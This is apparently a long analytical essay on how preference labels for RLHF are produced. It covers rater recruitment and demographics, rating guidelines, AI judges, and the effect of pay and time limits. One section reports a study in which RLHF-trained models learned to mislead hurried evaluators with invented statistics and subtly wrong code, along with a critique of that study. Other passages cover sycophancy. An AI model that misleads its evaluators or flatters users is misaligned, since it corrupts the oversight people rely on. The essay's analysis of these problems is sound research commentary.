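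The result from the new raters shows somewhat more, because they had not taken the screening test, though they came from the same vendors. But the comparison was easy, because GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions and often failed to do what the user asked. Most readers would probably choose InstructGPT whatever their values, so the agreement between the two sets of raters is weak evidence that they would also agree when choosing between blunt and gentle advice.

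The new, unscreened raters also agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, more than the screened team did. The paper doesn't explain why. The result suggests that a developer shouldn't assume screened raters will agree with each other more often, though it doesn't prove that the screening was useless, because the two groups may have judged different material.

A more informative check would be to pay some rejected applicants to label a few hundred of the same comparisons. If their labels lean the same way as the team's, the screening probably removed careless people, but if they consistently lean the other way on some topic, it removed people who shared a point of view. Even then, the check would include only people who applied for this kind of work, which most users and most of the public never do.

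### How much background changes a label

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, studied how people's identities and beliefs relate to what they call toxic. In the larger of two online studies, 641 people rated a small set of posts and answered questions about their politics and attitudes. More conservative participants, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. If a developer's raters lean strongly one way on these attitudes, its toxicity labels will probably be skewed too, and collecting more labels from the same pool won't correct the skew.

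PRISM, a dataset by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), extends this kind of work to chatbots. In it, 1,500 participants from 75 countries held about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models and scored the replies. Participants chose their own topics, though the researchers steered some conversations towards values or controversial subjects. Different groups raised different topics, and the ranking of the models depended on whose scores the researchers counted. A developer using such scores to pick its best model could therefore pick a different model if it recruited raters in a different region. PRISM is much broader than either company's team in 2022, but it too reaches only people who sign up for online studies and can take part in English.

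Recruiting a wide range of raters does not help much if the answers they compare are all alike. In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the answers of 21 leading models. The people's preferences varied far more than the models' answers. If a rater wants an answer that none of the models tends to give, the rater has to choose between two others, and the label does not show what the rater wanted.

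Other work finds that demographics are a poor guide to any one person's judgement. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, found that rater characteristics such as demographics and attitudes explained less than 10% of the variation in existing datasets of subjective ratings. Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained language models to predict individual ratings on five tasks. Giving the models each rater's demographic details improved the predictions, but mostly because the models learned the habits of particular raters. The models learned little about how traits such as age relate to ratings in general.

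These findings may seem to contradict Sap and colleagues, but both can be true. Take two equally large groups who rate how harmful an answer is, and suppose that ratings within each group follow a bell curve of the same width. If group membership explains a share $R^2$ of the variation, the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations within a group, is

$$d = 2\sqrt{\frac{R^2}{1-R^2}}$$

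At the top of Hu and Collier's range, where $R^2$ is 0.10, $d$ is about 0.67. Knowing somebody's group would then reduce the typical error in predicting their rating by only 5%. If one person from each group rated the answer, the one from the stricter group would give the higher harm rating about 68% of the time, so the developer would often guess wrong.

The effect on a whole pool is much bigger. Suppose a rater labels the answer harmful when their rating is above the midpoint between the two averages. About 63% of the stricter group would do so, and about 37% of the more lenient one. A developer that hired from only one group would therefore record a clear majority for "harmful" or for "harmless", depending on which group it chose. A single demographic trait will usually explain less than 10% of the variation in ratings, so most real gaps should be smaller than this. But a small gap is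 enough to reverse the majority on a close question.

A developer should therefore care about the mix of raters in its pool, but it should not treat any one of them as a spokesperson for a group. One Bangladeshi rater in their twenties cannot represent the views of young Bangladeshis. When an attitude affects the labels, as views on race did in Sap and colleagues' study, asking raters about it directly is probably more useful than guessing it from their age or nationality.

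Xu and colleagues argue that developers should choose raters the way a survey chooses its sample. The developer would define the population it wants to hear from, set quotas for the groups within it, and recruit through several channels to reach people one website would miss. It would also record raters' backgrounds so that it could correct an unbalanced pool by weighting. They accept that this costs more. The quotas could also run into the legal barrier to hiring contractors by demographic group that OpenAI described. A research study can more easily recruit participants by country or age, so a developer could perhaps keep its contractors for routine work and run a separate, properly sampled study on the questions where values differ most.

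The advice also depends on knowing which population the raters should represent. A sample that represents American adults is wrong for a chatbot with many users in Indonesia. A representative sample of either country is of little use for checking a drug dose.

### Who does the work in 2026

The supply of raters has changed a good deal since 2022, when MTurk workers produced about 80% of Anthropic's data. MTurk has since closed, as former MTurk worker Krista Pawloski recounts in *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race* (In These Times). Firms that recruit people with professional experience have grown quickly. The best known is Mercor, a San Francisco company that began in 2023 by matching engineers overseas with technology firms. It pays about 30,000 contractors a day, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The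 Star. Its chief executive announced $750 million of new funding in November at a valuation of $20 billion (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). InstructGPT had about 40 contractors, but the comparison is loose because much of Mercor's work doesn't involve choosing between two answers.

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese feature, explains the shift to professionals. According to the feature, the industry worried that training on ratings had produced chatbots that sounded clever but weren't reliable enough to be useful. Automatic checks had helped with programming, but none existed for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies began paying people in those trades to write detailed criteria for good work. Many contractors now write these criteria and model answers, and others grade answers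 against the criteria.

bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the higher-paid workers, whom vendors like to call experts, as professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who do this work in the evenings, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who can't find other work. They may well be good at their subjects, but they are the members of each profession who were available, and a surgeon with a full list of patients is less likely to be among them.

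The Chinese feature follows a woman it calls Katya, a former journalist who lost work in content marketing to AI. An AI interviewer called Melvin questioned her over her webcam, and some weeks later Mercor offered her a job. On her first project, several hundred people were writing sample requests, ideal answers and lists of criteria for an unnamed "client", but Mercor cancelled it within days. On the next, she rated real conversations with a chatbot, including whether its tone was suitable. Many users seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. Katya may have been an excellent judge of English prose, but nothing in the account suggests that anyone tested whether she could tell when a reply was too stiff or too familiar for a learner in Hanoi.

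Mercor also recruits people without a specialism. *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (Horgan, 2026) reprints an email inviting Horgan, a science journalist, to join Mercor's network of "generalist" experts, who write prompts and reference answers and grade what models produce. The sender cited his columns and books, an approach similar to Anthropic's earlier idea of judging raters by their writing. Horgan was unsure whether to accept because he dislikes the industry. If people with such objections tend to decline, their views will be scarce among raters whatever screening test is used.

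Less specialized work continues alongside this. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by a union and a campaign group, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. Big technology companies employed them through layers of contractors at a median of $15 an hour, whereas the advert that first reached Katya promised at least $45. In the survey, 87% said they were regularly given tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The respondents were not a random sample, and both organizations campaign on these issues, so the exact figure may not hold for the whole workforce. The finding still shows that a developer has to match people to tasks as well as hire them, because a chemistry degree doesn't help someone judge an answer about tenancy law.

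Hiring raters with credentials improves labels mainly on questions that have a factual answer. It does little to show what the public wants, and may make that harder to find out, because graduates and professionals vary less in education, and probably in income and outlook, than the people who use chatbots. A developer that moves its whole budget to specialists could get better medical answers but a less representative view of what counts as rude.

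Little is known about how the leading companies balance these needs. Chalkidis found details of hiring and of raters' backgrounds in a few early papers, but none for recent models. Google wrote that it considered diversity of gender, age and ethnicity for "certain" data projects on its first Gemini models, but did not make clear whether those included preference labels. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic stated that it works with several data work platforms, which are responsible for engaging and managing the workers. With this arrangement, a developer could easily know less about its raters than OpenAI learned from 19 survey replies. It can still require the vendor by contract to report where raters live, what test they passed, how many applicants failed it, and what share of the labels came from the busiest few raters.

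## Writing the guidelines, and having people or models apply them

Guidelines are the developer's written instructions on how raters should judge. They are the main way a developer makes labels reflect its own judgement instead of the rater's. A rater who likes warm, chatty answers may still mark one down because the developer has asked for brevity. But no guidelines cover every case, and raters use their own taste for the rest.

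### Two orders of priority at OpenAI

OpenAI defined three criteria for InstructGPT. A helpful answer follows the user's intention, even when the user phrases the question badly. A truthful answer is accurate and doesn't mislead. A harmless answer doesn't hurt people, property, institutions or the environment. The guidelines included examples, such as a reminder that "the president" may not mean the American one.

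These criteria often conflict. OpenAI had raters put helpfulness first when they labeled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because Ouyang and colleagues said they really cared about those two. They didn't use that order in training because it would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests. They would have had to decide which ones, even though the risks vary between applications, and the model might have started refusing innocent requests too.

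Under the guidelines for the final evaluation, raters were normally supposed to prefer the more truthful and harmless answer. They were supposed to prefer the more helpful one only if it was much more helpful, was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and didn't concern a high-stakes subject such as therapy, a loan application, or medical or legal advice.

Suppose a tenant asks how to reply to an eviction notice. Answer A is a complete, well-written letter, but it gives the deadline as 14 days when it is 10. Answer B gives the right deadline and suggests a tenants' advice service, but contains no letter. A is much more helpful. It is debatable whether A is only slightly less truthful. Only one number in a page of sound advice is wrong, but the tenant could lose their home because of it. Legal advice is a high-stakes subject, so B wins and the rater doesn't have to settle this. If the request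 had been for a birthday speech and the mistake had been the year of a pop song, A would have met all three conditions and won.

The training instructions put helpfulness first, so a rater following them would probably choose A for the tenant as well. The reward model would then learn to favour an answer that would score lower in the final evaluation.

The finished model did tend to put the user's request first. Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps their models' greatest limitation is that they usually follow instructions even when this could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 of the same size. But truthfulness improved anyway. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Perhaps raters considered invented facts unhelpful. OpenAI didn't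 train a second model on labels with the priorities reversed, so the effect of the order is unknown.

### Side effects and slips

Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedged when asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin partly because they had told raters to reward humility. This seems plausible, because a rater can easily see that an answer hedges but needs to know the subject to tell whether the doubt is justified.

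InstructGPT also hedged when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, replying that there was no clear answer and offering several theories. OpenAI's guidelines for the final evaluation warned against this kind of reply. They said that if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model should correct the premise rather than call the matter unclear. Ouyang and colleagues blame the sock answer mainly on a shortage of questions with false premises in the training data, but they tested neither this explanation nor the one about humility. A developer could test the humility explanation by giving two groups of raters the same few hundred pairs of answers, including the humility instruction for only one group, and counting how many more hedged answers that group chose.

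Guidelines can also contain simple mistakes. In its instructions for judging toxicity, OpenAI told raters to score how naturally a text continued on a scale from 0 to 2, then explained what scores of 1, 4 and 7 meant. OpenAI amended instructions that proved confusing, but labels from before and after an amendment follow different rules, even though they look the same in the dataset.

### Leaving the definitions to raters

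Anthropic's 2022 project had much less detailed guidelines because it mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves. Bai and colleagues thought human feedback was most valuable where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to write down, which suggests that a long rulebook could interfere with that feedback.

Anthropic also split help and harm into separate tasks, so workers didn't have to weigh one against the other. In one task, they asked the model for help and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, which training treated as the worse one. Reward models trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance on the other, while those trained on a mixture learned both. The raters' intuitions therefore defined each quality, but the researchers influenced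 the balance between the two when they mixed the data.

Relying on workers' intuitions worked fairly well. On a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, Anthropic's reward model chose the better answer 86% of the time, while people averaged 75%. Its most confident mistakes concerned honesty. In the worst, a user asks how US presidential elections work. The better reply is that the assistant doesn't know. The other is a fluent explanation with errors, including a total of 270 electors (there are 538, and 270 is the number needed to win). The reward models gave the fluent reply a much higher score. Bai and colleagues point out that researchers wrote that reply by hand, so it may have been unlike anything in the training data. But they also hadn't expected workers to check many facts, and a worker relying on intuition could easily miss an error in the number of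 electors.

### BeaverTails and the rise in agreement

*BEAVERTAILS* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers at Peking University tried to get 70 annotators to judge harm as they did. The annotators worked for a data-labelling company, AIJet, and had passed a test that required 90% agreement with the researchers' answers. Even so, the researchers rejected every batch in the first two weeks.

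At first, the annotators had to decide whether each answer was safe and rank several answers in one pass. They disagreed with the researchers about whether a factual mistake makes an answer harmful, and about how a chatbot should handle subjects like gun control. The researchers decided their criteria were too simple and split the work into two stages. Annotators first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation and animal abuse, and then ranked the answers. OpenAI had made a similar change when it stopped asking whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because that took too much speculation, and asked about specific faults instead.

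The new procedure raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%. Over two months of almost daily discussion of annotators' questions, agreement with the researchers rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. The contract required 90% on a sample of at least a tenth of each batch.

BeaverTails also had annotators rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They ranked first for helpfulness, ignoring safety and correctness, and then for harmlessness, placing every safe answer above every unsafe one. The tenant's two answers show how much the rankings depend on the instructions.

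| Instructions | Likely choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training data | A, the letter with the wrong deadline | Helpfulness comes first |
| InstructGPT, final evaluation | B, the right deadline without a letter | Legal advice is a high-stakes subject |
| Anthropic, helpfulness task | A, unless the rater knows the deadline | Raters rely on intuition and check few facts |
| BeaverTails, helpfulness | A | Correctness doesn't count |
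| BeaverTails, harmlessness | B | False information about the law is unsafe |

With two rankings, somebody else has to make the trade-off. Ji and colleagues trained one model to predict helpfulness, $R$, and another to predict harm, $C$, then trained the chatbot to maximize

$$R - \lambda C$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on harm. Say A has a helpfulness of 2 and a harm of 1, while B has 0.5 and −1. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, A wins by 1.5 to 1. With $\lambda$ at 1, B wins by 1.5 to 1. The training algorithm raises $\lambda$ for as long as the average harm score is above zero, so the developer's safety limit settles the balance and no rater does.

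Ranking helpfulness and harmlessness separately seemed to help. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting chatbot beat the starting model on helpfulness in 86% of comparisons and on harmlessness in 83%. For a chatbot trained on a single combined ranking, the figures were 65% and 69%. The two chatbots were also trained with different algorithms, so the separate rankings may not explain the whole gap.

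### Better judgement or closer compliance

The rise to about 90% shows that the annotators learned to answer as the researchers would. It is evidence of better judgement only where the researchers were right, and at least one of their examples looks wrong. The guidelines present it as a dangerous error to tell somebody that 4,000 mg of salt is safe if they control their other intake. The World Health Organization advises adults to eat less than 5 grams of salt a day, so 4 grams is within the limit. The researchers may have been thinking of sodium, for which 4,000 mg would be twice the recommended maximum. An annotator who knew this would have had to give a wrong answer to pass the quality check.

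Ji and colleagues saw the general danger. They didn't demand 100% agreement, partly because this risked adding more of the research team's own biases.

Some of the rise may also have come from an easier task. Two people who each tick a rare category of harm at random for 5% of answers will agree on 90.5% of answers, nearly always because neither ticked it. The paper doesn't specify whether the quality checks counted agreement on categories, on the overall safety label or on rankings.

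The annotators often disagreed with each other, which suggests that the rules left much to their own judgment. They agreed on whether an answer was safe 82% of the time, but on which of two answers was more harmless only 61% of the time, and on which was more helpful 62%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 90%, because an inspector checking a finished label may accept a defensible choice. Still, the guidelines seem to have worked much better for deciding whether an answer broke a rule than for deciding which answer was preferable, and preference training depends on the second decision.

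Both the guidelines and the prompts leave raters room for discretion. Ji and colleagues and OpenAI all told annotators to use their best judgement on close calls. OpenAI's trade-off rule also depends on the words "much", "slightly" and "high stakes". If two raters interpret each of these the same way 90% of the time, independently of the others, they will agree on all three only about 73% of the time. OpenAI's raters also marked about 8% of the prompts in the reward-model data as ambiguous.

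Following the guidelines is enough if raters are meant to extend the developer's judgement, but not if their ratings are meant to be evidence about what is harmful. To tell compliance from judgement, the developer can test raters on cases the guidelines don't mention and compare their answers with those of someone outside the project, such as a housing lawyer for the tenant's question. It can also ask raters, on a small sample, both what the guidelines require and what they would choose themselves. Where the two differ, the label reflects the developer's view, and the developer can check whether it still holds that view.

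### Project Lily

Developers rarely publish their current guidelines for raters, so the best recent account comes from a leak. In September, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, for the news site 404 Media, that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations and rating and critiquing the replies. According to internal documents, the contractors are training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, meaning less eager to flatter and agree, and not to talk as if it were human. OpenAI had earlier started withdrawing a ChatGPT update three days after its release because the update was sycophantic, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

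Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) relays more of the investigation. Reviewers check whether the reply answers the prompt, and look for condescension, emojis and "AI-speak". The rules allow ChatGPT to say that it found some information, but not to begin a sentence with "as a chef, I like to" or claim to know what an experience is like. Reviewers don't grade accuracy beyond obvious mistakes, and separate teams handle threats of harm. One reviewer, whose job paid over $50 an hour, called the work very rote and complained that the rules constantly change and often clash.

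Reviewers have much more discretion in judging sycophancy than in applying a ban on "as a chef", which leaves them almost none. If a user shares a poem and ChatGPT calls it lovely, the reviewer has to decide whether the poem is lovely. The user may well have enjoyed the compliment, so a reviewer who marks it down is putting OpenAI's view of what is good for users ahead of what this user would probably have approved of at the time. That may be the right decision, and the user might agree on reflection, but the label doesn't record the user's own choice.

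These reviewers know more about the user than InstructGPT's raters did. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, notes that they can see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt, which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. This should help the reviewers guess what the user wanted, but it also takes away some of the user's privacy. One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users wouldn't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

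OpenAI wrote most of its public Model Spec as direct instructions to the model, with an overview and commentary for human readers. Raters need a different kind of instruction, one that explains how to recognize the better of two imperfect answers. Outsiders can therefore read how OpenAI wants ChatGPT to behave, but they can't check whether its reviewers work from the same standard.

### When a model applies the rules

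A developer can also have a model apply its written criteria. Anthropic did this to measure sycophancy, in a study that the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 38% of those about spirituality. To assess whether praise was proportionate, the classifier also had to judge the merit of the ideas.

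Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022, uses such judgements for training. The developer writes a list of principles. A model drafts an answer, criticizes it against a principle and rewrites it, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers. Then a model compares pairs of answers and chooses the one in each pair that better fits a principle. The developer trains a reward model on those choices, as it would on human labels. In the original version, a model supplied the labels for harmlessness, while people still supplied those for helpfulness.

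The result still reflects the judgement of whoever wrote the principles and of the raters who labeled helpfulness. But a principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves as much room for interpretation by a model as by a person. The model interprets it using an idea of harm that it learned from its training text and earlier human feedback, and that nobody explicitly chose.

Rubrics leave less to the grader's judgment. A rubric is a list of criteria for one request, often with points attached, and experts in the subject may write it. A grading model then checks which criteria an answer meets. For the tenant, a housing lawyer might give 5 points for the correct deadline, 3 for a letter that is ready to send and 2 for pointing to free advice. A meets only the letter criterion and scores 3, while B meets the other two and scores 7. If the lawyer had given 8 points for the letter, A would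 have won by 8 to 7. The lawyer makes this trade-off before seeing the answers, and a good answer of a kind the lawyer didn't anticipate earns nothing. Checking a criterion is easy for a deadline and harder for something like an appropriate tone.

Models have some advantages over people as judges. They don't get tired, and a developer can have them relabel the whole dataset when the rules change, whereas old labels from human raters usually stay in the data. Hiring people also doesn't guarantee human judgement, since some contractors secretly use AI. But when one model does all the grading, a single misreading affects every label, while 40 raters are less likely to misread a rule in the same way.

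AI judges also tend to favour longer answers, answers from models similar to themselves, and whichever answer comes first. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* lists these biases from earlier research. A developer can easily catch the last one by showing the judge each pair in both orders and throwing out the label if the choice changes. Telling the judge to ignore the order is less dependable. Ji and colleagues included such an instruction in their GPT-4 prompt, although that prompt contained only one answer.

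Swapping the order does nothing about a preference for length or for similar models. The paper's remedy is to have the AI judge label some pairs that people have already labeled, measure how far the two sets of labels pull training apart, and subtract the difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{corrected}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{AI}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\left(\ell_i^{\text{AI}} - \ell_i^{\text{human}}\right)$$

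Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{AI}}$ is the average training loss on the large set of AI labels, and $\ell_i^{\text{AI}}$ and $\ell_i^{\text{human}}$ are the losses on human-labeled pair $i$ with the AI label and the human label. The weight $w_i$ adjusts for different models having written the two sets of answers. For example, suppose the AI judge chooses the longer answer in 70% of the human-labeled pairs, and people choose it in 55%. If the judge chooses the longer answer in 72% of a much larger set, the corrected figure is 57%.

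Simply mixing a few human labels into many AI labels doesn't generally remove the bias, according to the paper. In its experiments on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, the corrected methods came close to training on human labels alone. But the correction treats the human labels as the truth. If the raters chose longer answers because they were skimming, or because the guidelines told them to reward thoroughness, the corrected AI judge will favour longer answers too.

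## Time, pay and attention

If raters skim, the reward model learns what looks good to someone skimming. How closely raters read depends partly on how long they have and on how much pay they lose by taking longer.

### How far ten minutes goes

OpenAI's WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and answered questions with references. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) report in *WebGPT* that contractors took about ten minutes on average to compare two answers. They read the question, then one answer and its references, rated how trustworthy the sources were, and marked each claim for support and relevance. They did the same for the other answer, then compared the two on several points and chose an overall winner. For most of the project, contractors were required to complete all these steps only a tenth of the time, and otherwise just had to make the final choice. OpenAI paid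 by the hour, so contractors didn't lose money by reading a reference twice. At ten minutes each, the project's roughly 21,500 comparisons come to about 3,600 hours of work.

Nakano and colleagues asked contractors to judge whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim, because they thought checking facts from scratch would be difficult and subjective. The label therefore measured how well the sources the model had picked supported its answer.

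Google's contractors have described tighter conditions. In 2023 Bloomberg obtained documents about the people who checked answers from Bard, then Google's chatbot. OSNews quotes Bloomberg's finding that deadlines could be as short as three minutes, on subjects from medication doses to state laws. A Guardian investigation in September 2025 described a rater of Gemini's output who had dozens of tasks a day at roughly ten minutes each, according to the summary in Briefly's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* adds that these raters earned $16 to $21 an hour, and that one felt pressure to work faster while working on material about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Google replied that the ratings help it measure how well its systems work but don't directly affect its models. If so, these accounts are evidence of how Google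 tests its products, and only indirectly of how it trains them.

In a survey of data workers in the United States by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, more than half of those who received an estimated time for each task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately.

To see what a time limit allows, take the tenant who asks how to reply to an eviction notice. Suppose the request is 50 words long and each of the two answers is 400. A rater who has $T$ minutes, reads $W$ words at $v$ words a minute and needs $c$ minutes to look up a claim can check

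$$k = \frac{T - W/v}{c}$$

claims. With ten minutes, a reading speed of 240 words a minute and a minute and a half for each look-up, that is

$$k = \frac{10 - 850/240}{1.5} \approx 4.3$$

so the rater can check four claims. If each answer makes 20 factual claims, those four are a tenth of the total. A rater who picks them at random has a 10% chance of catching a single wrong deadline. With three minutes, the rater doesn't reach the end of the second answer. Checking all 40 claims would take a little over an hour. At $15 an hour, the median wage in the union survey, this would raise the labour cost of the label from $2.50 to about $16.

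Raters look up the claims that seem doubtful, which works well as long as the wrong claims seem doubtful.

The way raters are paid can further reduce the time they spend reading. Suppose a vendor pays $2.50 per comparison, assuming each takes ten minutes. A rater who finishes in five minutes earns $30 an hour, while one who spends 20 minutes finding the right eviction deadline earns $7.50. Hourly pay removes this penalty, though a rater who fears losing the job for being slow may still hurry. Waiting for work adds to the pressure. Two thirds of the workers in the union survey spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available.

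Pay also varies widely for similar work. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compared adverts open to US residents on December 4, 2026. For the typical kind of work, the best-paying platform offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. In law, medicine and finance, rates ranged from $24 to $300 an hour. People may earn less than these advertised rates once they count the time they spend waiting. Pay can also change during a project. GlobalLogic, which supplied many of Google's raters, first paid its "super raters" $28 to $32 an hour and later brought in others through third parties at $18 to $22, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. If the lower-paid raters read less closely, label quality would drop partway through the dataset.

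### Wrong answers that survive a quick check

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people with a time limit judged a model's answers before and after RLHF. The study used two tasks for which the researchers knew the right answers.

In the reading task, 35 people hired through Upwork saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. Groups of three to five readers with no time limit had settled the correct answers. In the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run it and write their own tests. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and didn't tell the evaluators which version of the model they were judging.

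For the reading task, the researchers trained the model with two reward models. One predicted people's verdicts on this kind of argument, and the other was based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users choose between two chatbots' answers.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in how often evaluators approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
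| Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers they approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' answers became barely more correct. In one of the reading conditions, evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin.

After training, the models' errors were harder to spot in a quick check. In the reading task, the models made up statistics that sounded authoritative and stopped contradicting themselves halfway through an argument. Evaluators usually checked programs with a few simple tests, and the trained model's wrong programs could pass all of them. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58%. But the untrained model's version was easier to read and often failed the evaluator's first test.

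Laziness doesn't seem to explain this. In the reading task, evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, so flipping a coin would have earned them three quarters of the maximum on average. They still used the full three minutes. Evaluators of programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, 558 seconds against 540. But three minutes was too short for the reading task, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which takes over 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. In the time allowed, an evaluator could read about a fifth of the passage or search for keywords.

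Wen and colleagues acknowledge limits in their experiment. It covered two narrow tasks and didn't compare evaluators of different ability. The evaluators judged only whether an answer was right, whereas raters in preference training usually choose between two answers. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. The evaluators' time limits never varied, so the results can't show how much a longer limit would have helped.

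*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later re-examination of the code by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, found a more serious problem, which is that much of the effect may come from major bugs. In the reading task, the reward models were never given the passage, so they could reward correct answers only by luck. The model in training was given only the opening of the passage, which in nearly nine cases out of ten was not enough to settle the question. It could therefore learn to be persuasive but could hardly learn to be right. Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, gave both models the full text, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human part of the study, the task-specific version or the programming task, where the software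 had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

Wen and colleagues replied that they left the passage out deliberately, because real raters with little time can't check a long article either. Simulating that limit is reasonable, but the paper should have said it was doing so, and a reward model that never sees the source has less to go on than a rater who skims it. The size of the increase is therefore a poor guide to what ordinary RLHF does. The critics accept that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead.

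Even before any RLHF, evaluators with three minutes were wrong about 41% to 43% of the time on questions that readers with unlimited time had settled. A label collected under those conditions would be weak evidence of which answer is correct, whatever the model had learned.

### Raters who let a model choose

Raters in a hurry can also hand the task to a chatbot. In September, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for doing this. The evidence is much stronger for some parts of the story than for others.

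Internal documents show that OpenAI's projects can include more than 10,000 contractors, some of whom check the work of others. These reviewers may not use AI themselves, including Grammarly and translation tools. They also may not use AI detectors, which the documents describe as unreliable, or explain to a colleague why they suspect AI, on the grounds that this would make AI use easier to hide. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, confirmed that its contracts ban the use of language models and that it removes anyone it catches using them.

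Two contractors told Cox that people had been dismissed for using AI. One admitted using it and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of their work. Only one contractor said that this happens "all the time" and that "tons" of people are caught. That may well be true, but Cox describes no document that gives a number.

A different contractor, who has worked on models for various AI companies, said they either paid no attention and chose at random, or picked the worst answer on purpose to sabotage the training. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. Nobody else in the report confirms this account, and Cox doesn't name the companies affected.

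Simple arithmetic supports some of that doubt. Suppose 80% of honest raters would choose answer A. If a tenth of the labels are random, A's share falls to 77%. If a tenth instead come from people who deliberately choose the answer they think is worse, it falls to 74%. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two answers' rewards shrinks from 1.39 to 1.21 in the first case and 1.05 in the second. Deliberate sabotage therefore does about twice as much damage as inattention, but A still wins comfortably in both cases.

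This is reassuring only if the saboteur is one of many raters. In the WebGPT project, five contractors supplied about half of the data, or around a tenth each. If one of them had behaved like Cox's source, the effect would have been the one just calculated. It would also have been uneven, because a busy rater may do most of the comparisons on one subject, where the worse answers could win.

Surveys suggest that people paid online for written answers often use AI. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers, conducted between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected such answers, 44 had noticed some written by AI. This figure doesn't measure the share of answers written by AI, and the other researchers may have missed some, since the most experienced researchers reported AI use more often. Nine of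 the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey themselves. The paper also cites a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers relied on language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a site for recruiting survey-takers, admitted using them for open-ended questions.

These figures concern writing. A rater who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better submits only a click, which has no writing style that could reveal the chatbot's help. But a click takes so little effort that raters may have less reason to ask. AI use is probably more common in projects that also require a written critique, and easier to detect.

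The usual signs of chatbot use are weak evidence. Of the 44 researchers, 28 had noticed AI-like style, 28 unusually fast work, and 14 close similarity between different workers' answers, but an honest worker can also write blandly or quickly. Speed is the more useful sign for a developer, because a rater who finishes a ten-minute comparison in 40 seconds hasn't read it, whether or not they used a chatbot.

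### Answers without an opinion

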